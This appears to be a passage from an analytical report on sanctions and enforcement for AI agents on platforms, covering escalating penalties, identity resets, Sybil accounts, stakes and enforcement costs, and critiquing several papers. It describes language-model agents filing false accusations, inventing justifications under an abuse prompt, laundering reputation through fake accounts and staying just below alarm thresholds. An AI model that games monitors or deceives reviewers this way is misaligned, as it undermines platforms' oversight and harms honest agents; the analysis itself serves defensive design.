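Larger penalties are unlikely to deter the protester, who accepts the sanction as part of the protest, or the troll, who wants it. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that trolling should lead a platform to review its sanctions, since a fine doesn't deter someone who is happy to pay it. For a rich owner, the platform might replace the fine with a suspension.

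The proposal relies on agents to give their reasons, and a language model can make up a good reason for almost anything. Ye and Steinhardt's explicit abuse prompt told agents to invent such reasons. Under the proposed rules, a justification must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account of what happened, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. An invented emergency could easily pass these tests. But only a justified exception, or to some extent an excuse, reduces an agent's sanction. A false claim of civil disobedience gains the agent only a log entry, so a platform could accept protests readily while requiring evidence for emergencies.

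Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested the scheme. They assume that the platform classifies every case correctly, and they leave appeals to future work. They don't say how these categories should affect an escalating penalty. If every sanctioned breach counted, a persistent protester's penalties would increase as fast as a persistent cheat's, and the protester would eventually be banned. A platform that wants to keep hearing from protesters could give them the same modest sanction each time, as long as the norm they break doesn't protect anyone from serious harm.

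## Starting again under a new identity

An escalating penalty works only if the second offence goes on the same record as the first. Under EscRepVote's default settings, one false report lowers a new agent's reporting reliability score from 2/3 to 1/3, and the agent then needs six valid reports to return to 2/3. If its owner registers it again under a new name, the score returns to 2/3 immediately. Escalation therefore deters an owner only if the drawbacks of starting again outweigh the benefit of the restored score.

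If agents can freely take new identities, the penalty never escalates, because every false report counts as a first offence. In the earlier example, an agent accuses the same honest rival in 14 rounds. Under one name, it gets a single check and a 5% chance of removing the rival, assuming its separate reports don't accumulate. With a new name each round, it gets 14 checks and a 51% chance, the same as under Checked.

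Charging a moderate price for new identities only caps the penalty for a false report at that price. Suppose a new identity costs its owner as much as 20 valid reports. The cheapest plan is then to offset the first false report with six valid ones and the second with 12, and to start again under a new identity after the third. Each cycle of three false reports costs the equivalent of 38 valid ones, or about 13 per false report, and the owner can repeat it indefinitely. With a lasting identity, offsetting the twentieth false report alone would take 120 valid ones.

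Ye and Steinhardt leave this problem to future work. Designs such as the paid monitoring of Alechina and colleagues depend less on agents keeping the same identity, because they block a bad post instead of punishing its author.

### One owner, many accounts

An owner that runs several identities at once (a Sybil attack) doesn't have to abandon any of them. It can keep one account with a clean record for advertising and use others only to accuse competitors. EscRepVote gives an account that has never posted anything the same influence over reports as any other newcomer. Backfire doesn't prevent this either, because it bans only the throwaway account that filed the false report.

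Extra accounts also make it easier to launder a reputation. An owner that can't find enough violators to report can create one. It registers a new account, has that account post something blatantly deceptive, and reports the post from the account whose score the owner wants to raise. The verifier correctly upholds the report, so the owner gains one valid report by registering one account.

### Why newcomers have to pay

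In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible when people can change their names for free. In their model, strangers are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. Everybody can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name. A share u of the players leaves each period, and new players replace them.

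If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. But if players can change names freely, one can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Everyone could instead defect forever after any defection. That deters name changes, but a single accidental defection then ends cooperation for the whole community.

What does work is to make newcomers pay their dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from defecting and starting again:

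1. Let u be 0.1, and let established players defect against newcomers a share d of the time. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains a player 1.
2. In the next period, a newcomer meets an established player 90% of the time and loses 2 whenever that player defects. It also misses the 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and gaining 1 by defecting. Being new therefore costs 1.9 × d.
3. The player has a 90% chance of still being there to pay. The dues deter it if 0.9 × 1.9 × d is at least 1, so d must be about 0.58.

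The average loss to the community is u / (2 − u), or 5.3% of what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers must be enough worse off than established players that nobody wants to start again, and honest newcomers share this disadvantage because they can't be distinguished from returning cheats.

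The form of the dues also affects how much is wasted. With a defection, the newcomer loses 2 but the established player gains 1, so only half the loss is wasted. Schemes that make newcomers start with low-value dealings waste more, because nobody gains what the newcomer loses. On the advertising platform, showing newcomers' posts to fewer users would waste relatively little, since most of the lost votes would go to other agents.

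### A lower starting score

Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a newcomer's accusation can start a check on its own, because a newcomer's score equals the threshold for a check. The platform could require newcomers to build a record first by keeping the threshold at 2/3 and lowering the starting score. With a prior of a valid and b false reports, a newcomer then needs 2b − a valid reports before its accusations can start a check on their own.

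With a = 2 and b = 4, the starting score is 1/3 and the dues are six valid reports. Recovering from a first false report also takes six, so a new identity no longer offers a shortcut. But recovering from a second false report takes 12, so an agent in that position would still start again. To prevent this, the platform needs dues of 12, which means a starting score of 2/9. In general, every honest newcomer must first make as many valid reports as a cheat would need to recover from the heaviest penalty that the platform wants to be able to impose.

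Six valid reports is a lot to require where reports are rare, and an honest agent might never make that many in a 15-round simulation. Its score may not rise at all, because its reports would no longer start the checks that could raise it. Every agent would be in this position when the platform opened.

An owner with many accounts would gain full influence more easily. Two newcomers with scores of 1/3 can start a check together, and both get credit if the verifier upholds their report. If they report six accounts that the owner has set up to be caught, both reach 2/3, so eight registrations produce two accounts with full influence. A lower starting score makes an attack more expensive only in proportion to the price of registering, so it can't replace that price.

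### Entry fees and single identities

A platform could charge for identities directly. Friedman and Resnick object that the same fee matters more to some people than to others. Suppose money matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one. With the payoffs above, a fee has to be about 111 to stop the rich player from defecting and paying again, but the poor player can expect to earn only 10 over its whole time in the game, so it will stay away. A fee low enough for poor players would let rich ones cheat regularly.

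Even a free registration form can discourage good contributions. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, from the Community Data Science Collective, describes a study by Hill and Shaw of 136 wikis that began to require accounts. Low-quality contributions fell, but high-quality ones fell much more, partly because people who already had accounts contributed less. A form probably works even worse against software, because a program can easily fill it in a thousand times.

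Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once per community. A trusted intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside. Other members know that the holder can't get a second pseudonym of this kind, but neither they nor the intermediary knows who the holder is. Anyone may still join under an ordinary name, but other members will distrust them for it.

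This restores full cooperation in their model, apart from mistakes, and excludes nobody for being poor. For software agents, the single identifier would have to belong to the owner, because one person can have good reasons to run 50 agents.

### How reputation creates temptation

A platform can also make starting again expensive by requiring a stake, a deposit that honest agents get back. An agent forfeits some or all of its stake if the platform finds that it has offended, which blockchain developers call slashing. Unlike an entry fee, a stake requires a way to decide who has offended, but a platform with a verifier already has one.

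Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, work out how large the stake should be for an agent that handles other people's money or orders. The agent's reputation, here a rating of its general conduct, brings in business. More business makes honesty more valuable, because the agent has more future income to lose, but it also increases the amount the agent can steal at once.

With some of their letters changed, let

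- Y be the business entrusted to the agent in one period
- γ the fee it earns per unit of business
- θ the share of the business it could steal
- σ the stake per unit of business
- δ the cost of tying up one unit of stake for a period
- E the cost of doing the work well
- Z the cost of starting again after a theft.

An honest agent earns its fees, minus the cost of the stake and of the work:

honest payoff = γ × Y − δ × σ × Y − E.

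An agent that steals keeps what it takes, minus the stake and the cost of starting again:

payoff from theft = (θ − σ) × Y − Z.

Now consider a short-sighted agent that compares only these two amounts. Setting E to zero, theft doesn't pay if

σ ≥ (θ − γ − Z/Y) / (1 − δ).

Suppose an agent can steal half of the business it handles, earns a 5% fee, pays 10% of the business to start again, and has a capital cost of 2% of its stake. The stake must be at least 0.35 / 0.98, or about 36%, of the business. An agent entrusted with $10,000 would post $3,571. If it stole $5,000, it would lose the stake and spend $1,000 on a new identity, leaving $429. If it stayed honest, it would earn $500 in fees and pay $71 for the stake, which also leaves $429.

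The required share rises as the agent's business grows. If the business increases to $100,000 and a new identity still costs $1,000, the stake must be 45%, because the cost of starting again is now small compared with the business. Leaving out E also makes the threshold too low for agents that work hard. If good work costs another 2% of the business, the stake in the original example must be 38%.

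A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the platform catches every theft. If it catches half, and only the thieves it catches have to start again, the stake must be about 83% of the business. If it catches two in five, the stake must exceed the business, and few honest agents could afford that.

### What the future adds

In the full model of Gatta and colleagues, the agent takes future income into account, discounted by a factor of η per period. Its reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), and both attract business. Each period, the agent decides whether to steal and, if not, how much effort to put into its work.

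A better reputation always makes the agent better off, but it doesn't always make the agent more honest. When reputations change very slowly, the temptation to steal grows with reputation if

θ − σ > (γ − δ × σ) / (1 − η).

The left side is what the agent gets by stealing one unit of business. The right side is the value of the fees it would earn, minus the cost of the stake, from one unit of business in every period forever. Without a stake, an agent with η = 0.95 compares 0.5 with 1.0, so a better reputation makes it less inclined to steal. An impatient agent with η = 0.8 compares 0.5 with 0.25, so it becomes more dangerous as people trust it more. With a 36% stake, the impatient agent compares 0.14 with 0.21, so a better reputation makes it less inclined to steal too.

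Whether the agent steals depends on how much business a new identity attracts. For the patient agent with no stake and a reputation that hardly changes, honest work is worth 1.0 per unit of its present business, while one theft brings 0.4 after the cost of starting again. If nobody will deal with a newcomer, the agent stays honest. But if a new identity immediately attracts more than about a quarter of the old one's business, the agent does better by stealing and starting again indefinitely. With the 36% stake, it never gains by doing this, however much business newcomers get.

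Gatta and colleagues also find that forcing an offender to start again generally deters theft better than letting it carry on with a damaged record. In their study, new identities start close to the bottom, at 0.01 on scales that run to 1 for both level and maturity. In EscRepVote, by contrast, a fresh start is better than the punished record, so forcing an offender to take a new identity would benefit it.

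These results apply to an agent that calculates its payoffs, and the work included no tests of language models. That matters less here than it did for fines on individual agents, because the owner usually decides whether to open a new account and can calculate whether doing so is worthwhile.

### What stakes cost honest agents

In the example, tying up the stake costs the honest agent $71 of its $500 in fees, or 14%. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake also never raises an honest agent's effort, and may lower it. Good work brings in more business later, but each unit of that business is worth less if the agent has to post a deposit for it. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce the burden.

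Deposits could even backfire by making honest work unprofitable if they are expensive enough. At a capital cost of 0.2, a stake of 25% would use up the entire 5% fee. Gatta and colleagues assume this case does not arise and leave it to future work.

Their model also leaves out wrongful slashing. If a platform wrongly took the stakes of 1% of honest agents each period, honest agents would lose another $36 on average in the example, 1.5 times the capital cost. Stakes are safer when a violation can be proved mechanically, as with a payment that never arrived, than when a small language model has to decide whether an advertisement is misleading.

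Reducing what an agent can steal can be cheaper than requiring a large stake. ERC-8183, a draft standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work. If this cut the share an agent could steal from 0.5 to 0.2, the required stake would fall from 36% to 5%.

### What today's identity systems supply

The best-known identity system for agents on blockchains is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for Ethereum in August 2025. It sets up three public registries. One gives each agent an identifier, one holds feedback from clients, and one holds evidence from third parties that have checked the agent's work. RNWY, a company that offers identities for agents, reports that the standard went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and that more than 24,000 agents registered within a week. RNWY still listed the standard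 as a draft in June 2026. The number of registrations doesn't show how many of the agents do any work or how many different owners they have.

The history of an ERC-8004 identifier stays public, but an owner can abandon an identifier with a bad record and register another. Gatta and colleagues distinguish a protocol identity, which is an entry in a registry, from an economic identity, which can be traced to somebody who can be made to pay. ERC-8004 guarantees only a protocol identity.

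An identifier can also pass to a new owner with its reputation intact. According to Ethereum's published specification, each identifier is a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer ownership. A cheat could therefore buy an identifier with a good record, and no starting score for new identifiers would prevent this.

The feedback has the same weakness as the identifiers. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, notes that anyone requesting a summary of an agent's feedback from the registry has to specify which reviewers to count, because fake reviewers could otherwise swamp the results. Each platform therefore has to decide which reviewers to trust. ERC-8004 also doesn't link an agent's identities on different blockchains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking them, so that a record of slashing would stay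 with the agent even after it cut its link to the chain where it had offended. This would help only with agents whose owners had chosen to link the identities.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, go further by proposing that every agent be traceable to a responsible human through a chain of ownership, so that sanctions reach that person. This would supply the economic identity that ERC-8004 lacks, if the registrar can tell a real owner from someone paid to lend their name. It would also make owners easier to track. ACTA warns that ERC-8004's public identifiers and wallet addresses can already be combined into a single traceable profile, and suggests credentials that prove a fact about the holder without revealing the holder's identity. A credential that proved only "this owner has no other account here" would come close to Friedman and Resnick's single identifier.

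A platform that knew who owned each agent could keep one reliability score per owner, so owners would gain nothing by opening new accounts. But it couldn't apply EscRepVote's penalty unchanged. Suppose an honest owner runs 100 agents that file ten reports each, and 5% of the reports are wrong. The owner would have 950 valid reports and 50 false ones, for a score of 0.20, far below the threshold. Rubinstein's test, which tolerates mistakes up to the rate that accidents explain, would allow about 64 false reports, so the owner would remain in good standing.

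## What enforcement costs and how much is worth having

A stake ties up an honest agent's money, and every other part of enforcement has a price too. A platform that stamped out every violation would probably spend more on checks, and drive away more honest agents, than the violations were worth. The best level of enforcement is the one that minimises the total of four costs:

total = checking + remaining harm + wrongful sanctions + lost honest activity.

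- Checking is what the platform spends on verifiers, audits and payments to monitors.
- Remaining harm is the damage from violations that enforcement doesn't prevent.
- Wrongful sanctions are the losses of compliant agents that the platform punishes by mistake.
- Lost honest activity is the value of the posts, reports and sign-ups that honest agents give up for fear of such a mistake.

Becker's total, described earlier, covers the first two terms and the cost of punishing offenders, but has no term for the innocent.

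Suppose 1,000 agents each post once a day, and 100 of them would gain by breaking a norm. The gain is just under 5 for 50 of these agents, just under 10 for 30, just under 20 for 15, and just under 40 for the remaining five. The fine is 50, a check costs 1, and a violation does 15 units of harm. The verifier recognises every violation in the posts it checks, but it also convicts 1% of the compliant ones. Each wrongful conviction makes its victim pay the fine and leads other honest agents to withhold posts worth 20.

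| Share of posts checked | Checking | Remaining harm | Wrongful sanctions | Lost honest activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 100 | 750 | 48 | 19 | 917 |
| 20% | 200 | 300 | 98 | 39 | 637 |
| 40% | 400 | 75 | 199 | 80 | 754 |
| 80% | 800 | 0 | 400 | 160 | 1,360 |

Of these levels, 20% is the best, although 20 violations a day still get through. A platform that counted only the first two costs would choose 40%, because it would overlook the extra 142 that honest agents lose. (The platform does receive the fines, but if it counted wrongful ones as income it would have a reason to convict innocent agents.)

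The numbers are invented, but the general pattern should be common because the first checks deter the many agents with little to gain from breaking the norm, while later checks deter only the few with a lot to gain.

### Fewer checks and larger sanctions

A platform can spend less on checks by following Becker's advice to check rarely and fine heavily. If an agent gains 10 from a violation and the platform halves the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the sanction needed for deterrence rises from 50 to 100, and the platform pays for half as many checks.

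If the platform halves its checks and doubles the sanction, the effect on compliant agents depends on where mistaken sanctions come from. Suppose a compliant agent has a 2% chance of being wrongly sanctioned at the original level, for an average loss of 1. If mistakes happen only during random checks, the chance falls to 1% and the average loss stays at 1. But if mistakes come from rivals' false accusations, which don't become rarer when the platform checks less, the chance stays at 2% and the average loss doubles to 2.

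The required sanction more than doubles, because the risk of a wrongful sanction also weakens deterrence. It has to exceed 10 / (0.2 − 0.02), or about 56, at first and 10 / (0.1 − 0.02), or 125, afterwards. The average loss to a compliant agent then rises from 1.1 to 2.5.

Doubling the fine while halving the number of honest agents wrongly fined keeps their average loss the same, but each agent fined loses twice as much. An owner with 60 units can survive a wrongful fine of 50 but not one of 100, and after the larger fine the platform would also lose everything that owner's agent would have done. A platform whose only sanction is removal can't double the penalty.

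### What the verifier costs

Ye and Steinhardt measured only the first of the four costs. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the runtime verifier processed in each simulation and divided that number by the count for Checked, which verifies every report. The table shows the result for EscRepVote.

| Bad agents | Social media | Chatbot | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.06 |
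| Aggressiveness-only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| Subtle abuse | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Explicit abuse | 1.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

EscRepVote used fewer tokens than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but 71% more in one. The ratio of its token use to Checked's averages 0.99 over the 12 settings. RepVote used fewer tokens than Checked in only five settings, and its ratio averages 1.03. Backfire used fewer in nine, and its ratio averages roughly 0.95, though this average depends on a single fishery setting where it used only 14% as many tokens as Checked.

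EscRepVote runs fewer checks because it uses the reliability score for reports as a filter. In the earlier example of an agent that falsely reports the same honest rival in 14 rounds, Checked runs the verifier 14 times. EscRepVote runs it once if the agent's separate reports are not added together, and four times if they are.

Ye and Steinhardt don't explain why EscRepVote sometimes used more verifier tokens than Checked. One likely reason is that they measured tokens per simulation, and a mechanism that keeps more agents on the platform will receive more reports. In the fishery, a run also ends early if the fish stock collapses or fewer than two agents remain, which leaves nothing more to verify. Backfire's figure may be only 14% because it removed so many reporters in the first few rounds that few were left to file reports. Low token use can therefore be a sign that enforcement worked or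 that the platform emptied. Tokens per violator removed, or per round that an agent stayed active, would be a better measure.

According to the abstract, the new mechanisms penalise violations "at comparable or lower cost than baselines". That is fair on average, but cost ratios of 1.30, 1.40 and 1.71 are hardly comparable. The claim also can't include Naive, which bans every reported agent and uses no verifier. EscRepVote cost less than Backfire in six settings, more in five and the same in one.

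Reducing wrongful convictions may also save more than reducing verifier tokens. In the worked example with 20% of posts checked, a filter that removed a quarter of the checks would save 50. A verifier that made half as many wrongful convictions would save about 69, and would be worth using even if each check cost a third more. The runtime verifier in these experiments was a very small model, so a better one might well save more than any filter can.

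### Varying the strictness of enforcement

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests several levels of enforcement in SWARM, a simulator in which agents propose interactions to each other. The software uses signs such as task progress, repeated work and rejections by a verifier to estimate the probability that each interaction is harmful. "Toxicity" is the average of this probability over the interactions that agents accept, and "welfare" appears to be the sum of the agents' payoffs.

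In the most striking comparison, welfare was 40% lower under strict governance than under none (108.50 against 181.38), and toxicity was 0.300 in both. The two scenarios also differ in their agents and payoffs, so governance may not explain the lower welfare. The ungoverned scenario has three honest agents, an opportunist and a deceiver, while the strict one adds a second opportunist and an adversary that tries to do as much harm as possible. A harmful interaction does 3 units of harm to others in the strict scenario and 2 in the ungoverned one. Governance may even have reduced toxicity, since a worse population produced the same amount.

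Other tests in the same study allow a fairer comparison, because they change one setting at a time. They seem to use the strict scenario, since the result at that scenario's freeze threshold and audit rate is again 108.50. All results are averages of five runs.

| What varies | Level | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze threshold | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
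| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| Share of interactions audited | 0% | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| | 25% | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| | 50% | 0.300 | 106.7 |
| Share of reputation kept each period | 70% | 0.303 | 108.2 |
| | 90% | 0.299 | 109.5 |
| | 100% | 0.292 | 117.7 |

The freeze temporarily suspends an agent when its own toxicity exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.20 was disastrous, probably because it led to wrongful sanctions. In a separate check of the scoring formula, honest agents had an average toxicity of about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 would freeze them along with everybody else.

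Tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 lowered welfare by 26%, but it also lowered toxicity by 8%, so this part of strict governance did improve safety. The welfare figure mostly leaves out harm to others, which matters when judging whether the improvement was worth the loss of welfare.

Aiersilan and Savitt tested the effect of charging agents for the harm they caused. As the charge rose from nothing to the full amount, welfare fell from 262 to −68, although the harm itself did not change (toxicity stayed at exactly 0.315). At the full amount, the formulas charge each of the two parties for the whole harm, so they count it twice. Counting it once is equivalent to a half charge, which gives a welfare of 97. The reported fall into negative welfare is therefore mostly a result of counting the harm twice.

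A rough calculation suggests that the freeze was worth having once harm to others is counted, even though it seemed to reduce welfare by a quarter. In the strict scenario, a beneficial interaction is worth 2.5 to the two parties, while a harmful one loses them 1.5 and harms others by 3. At a toxicity of 0.327, an average interaction brings the parties 1.19 and harms others by 0.98, for a net value of 0.21. At 0.300, the figures are 1.30 and 0.90, for a net value of 0.40. Judging by the fall in welfare, the tighter threshold eliminated about a third of the interactions. The remaining two-thirds would still be worth about a quarter more in total than all of them were before. This estimate ignores taxes, audit penalties and the value of reputation.

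### What scripted agents can't show

Audits had almost no effect on toxicity, which was 0.2985 with no audits and 0.2986 when the simulator audited 5% of interactions. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that deterrence may already reach its limit at low audit rates, or that the penalty was too weak. The first explanation doesn't fit, because toxicity would then have dropped between no audits and 5%.

The agents in these tests mostly follow fixed scripts, as Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge. They cannot change their behaviour to avoid an audit penalty, so nothing could have deterred them. The audit test shows how much such agents lose to penalties, but not how well audits would work on agents that can change their behaviour.

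The same applies to reputation. Toxicity was lowest and welfare highest when the platform never let reputations fade, but this result doesn't settle the earlier question of whether to forget old offences. A scripted agent never reforms, so forgetting its past can only lose information. Reputation also counts directly toward an agent's payoff in this simulator, so letting it fade automatically lowers welfare.

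Two other results suggest what happens when behaviour does change. In one scenario, three of the eight agents were scripted to stay just inside the freeze threshold. This scenario had the highest welfare, at 355, but toxicity rose to 0.353. In a companion experiment that charged agents fully for harm, Aiersilan and Savitt added a rule that decided which interactions to accept and adapted to experience. Toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%.

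### A promised ceiling on violations

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), asks how strong enforcement must be to keep violations below a ceiling. The proposed system logs what agents do and raises an alarm when their behaviour shifts. It then estimates how responsible each agent is and penalises the most responsible ones for a fixed number of steps.

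Let λ be the penalty per step, H the number of steps it lasts, g the most an adversary can gain per step, and α the rate of false alarms. Alqithami claims that if λ × H exceeds g, the long-run share of violations is at most

α × H / (λ × H − g).

With α = 0.05, H = 25 and g = 1, a penalty of 0.05 per step meets the condition, since 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, which exceeds g. But the ceiling is then 1.25 / 0.25, or 500%, which rules nothing out. The proof relies on a stronger condition than the theorem states, namely that λ × H exceeds g + α × H. In this example, the ceiling drops below 100% only if the penalty is above 0.09.

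The condition also compares 25 steps of penalties with one step of gains. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, an adversary that offends at every step gains up to 25 and loses 2.5 in penalties. To make offending unprofitable, the penalty per step has to exceed the gain per step, so λ must be above 1. Alqithami assumes this when describing how the system works, but the theorem doesn't require it.

Some of the other assumptions are harder to repair:

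- Between alarms, the proof lets violations occur only at the rate α. But α is the rate at which the detector raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and it places no limit on the violations that the detector misses. An adversary that stays just below the alarm threshold never pays the penalty, and the paper's own threat model allows for such adversaries.
- The system multiplies the penalty by the agent's share of responsibility, so two equal conspirators each pay half.
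- Agents must change their behaviour less and less as time passes. On an open platform, new agents and updated models would break this assumption.
- The proof turns penalties directly into fewer violations, as if every agent responded to them.

As written, the proof doesn't establish the ceiling. The abstract also states the condition as the cost of intervention exceeding the adversary's payoff, which misleads anyone setting a budget. An adversary responds to what it has to pay, and a fine that is expensive for the offender can be cheap for the platform.

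### 87,480 runs

The experiments are separate from the proof and more informative. Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two games with up to 100 agents, comparing nine methods across 324 combinations of settings. The agents were small programs that learned by trial and error, not language models. In one game, the agents requested shares of a limited resource, and a request above a set size broke the norm.

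The full system produced fewer violations than learning without any enforcement in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the median change in welfare was just 0.4%. However, the reduction is relative to a very high rate. In the standard resource game with 50 agents, the share of violations fell from 75% to 63%, so most of the harm remained. The benefit also shrank as the population grew. With 500 agents, the reduction was 1.5%, or 4.1% if one agent in 20 was an adversary.

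The small change in welfare doesn't reflect the resources used by the logs, detectors and messages, because welfare includes only the agents' rewards. Alqithami found that running time and message traffic grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. A platform with 500 agents would therefore need about five times as much of both as one with 100, for a smaller relative improvement.

Alqithami also tested the parts of the system separately. With 50 agents, penalties alone left violations at 75%, the same as no enforcement. Containment, which overrides the decisions of the agents most responsible so that they can't choose a forbidden action, reduced violations to 63% without any penalties. Since the whole benefit came from containment and the theorem is about penalties, it is hard to accept Alqithami's conclusion that local penalties are enough.

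The simplest option, which also used the fewest resources, was a fixed limit that cut every request down to the permitted size. It eliminated violations, and welfare was 5% higher than under the full system. This is regimentation, and it works here because the norm is a number that software can apply before the agent acts. A platform should look for norms of this kind first, since enforcing them requires no reports, scores or penalties.

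### Adjusting sanctions as the system runs

A designer can build a table like the one at the start of this section only by knowing how agents will respond to each level of enforcement. Fagundes and colleagues assume that the designer knows this. In their model, agents weigh the penalty against the chance of detection, and stricter enforcement costs more. The designer compares the cost of each level with how well a population of selfish agents would comply.

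A designer without this knowledge can start with a guess and correct it. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for a simulated ring road, where the city's goals are short travel times and few stationary cars. One norm sets a €100 fine for exceeding 50 km/h, and another sets a €20 fine for driving less than two metres behind the car ahead.

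The system estimates how much each type of driver would pay to break each norm. It also learns from traffic data how much obeying a norm helps the city's objectives in different conditions, such as heavy traffic or an obstacle on the road. It does this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on each other. It then revises the fines.

For example, suppose cautious drivers would pay up to €30 to speed and bold ones up to €120. A fine of €100 slows only the cautious drivers, and slowing everybody would take a fine of more than €120. If the city finds from its data that traffic flows well once the cautious drivers slow down, it has no reason to raise the fine. On an empty road, speeding may not delay anybody, so the city could lower the fine.

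Dell'Anna and colleagues use data to determine whether obeying a norm helps, whereas most of the designs discussed so far treat every violation as harmful. By their account, an earlier scheme by Cardoso and colleagues also assumes that violations are always bad, but keeps trying to lower the sanctions to leave agents as free as possible.

Dell'Anna and colleagues report that their methods quickly found the best revisions of the initial fines in a traffic simulator. But the methods assume accurate estimates of what drivers would pay, and competing owners have reasons to mislead a platform that makes such estimates. An agent could comply whenever it faced even a small fine, wait for the platform to settle on that fine, and then break the norm when doing so would bring a large gain.

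A platform could still use the general method. It would need to measure the four costs regularly, which it could do with small samples. It could estimate how many violations remain by thoroughly auditing randomly chosen posts, and how many convictions are wrong by rechecking some of them with a stronger verifier. Lost honest activity is the hardest to measure, because the platform can't observe posts that nobody wrote. It could audit some groups of agents more often than others and see whether owners with clean records post less in the groups it audits more.

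### Punishing on a budget

An agent that punishes another also loses something. For instance, a peer in a file-sharing network that blocks a free-rider loses access to whatever files the free-rider does share. *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment* (Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, 2016) studies what happens when agents have limited resources for punishment.

Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which agents punish those who break a norm and also those who fail to punish. The second rule, called a metanorm, gives agents a reason to enforce the norm despite what they lose by doing so. Each agent has a boldness, its probability of breaking the norm, and a vengefulness, its probability of punishing. In the version the researchers use, agents adjust both as they learn which behavior benefits them. The norm takes hold if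 boldness ends up low and vengefulness high.

Metanorms can use up a lot of resources. Suppose one agent in a group of ten breaks the norm while the others watch. Six of them punish it and three do nothing, so each of the six then punishes all three. That makes 24 punishments for one violation. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave each agent a limited budget for punishment, renewed every round, the norm took hold only in limited cases.

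Adapting the punishment to the offender's record lets an agent punish more violations with the same budget. The agent remembers what others did recently and punishes regular offenders more severely than occasional ones, using units of its budget in proportion to the severity. Suppose an agent has ten units to spend in a round and sees eight violations, one by a regular offender and seven by first-time offenders. If every punishment uses 3 units, it can punish only three of the eight. If it uses 3 on the regular offender and 1 on each of the others, it can punish them all. Mahmoud and colleagues found that when resources were scarce, adaptive punishment also had to take account of the agent's available resources before the norm could take hold.

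This justifies escalating penalties without inferring an agent's motives from its record. Light first sanctions save resources for the agents that need heavier ones. But the argument applies only if heavier sanctions take more resources to impose, as when blocking a peer for longer means going without its files for longer. It doesn't apply to a central platform that issues fines, because a fine of 100 takes about as much effort to impose as a fine of 10.

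A platform has to ration its checks. EscRepVote does this by the reporter's record alone, however serious the accusation. Suppose an agent with a reporting score of 1/3 accuses another of emptying customers' accounts, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Another agent, with a score of 0.9, reports a broken link that does 5. Multiplying the score by the harm gives 333 for the first report and 4.5 for the second, yet EscRepVote would check the broken link and wait for a second witness to the theft. A platform could instead rank reports by this product. It would have to set the harm itself, based on the norm in question and the number of customers affected, because a reporter that chose the figure could always move its own accusation to the top.
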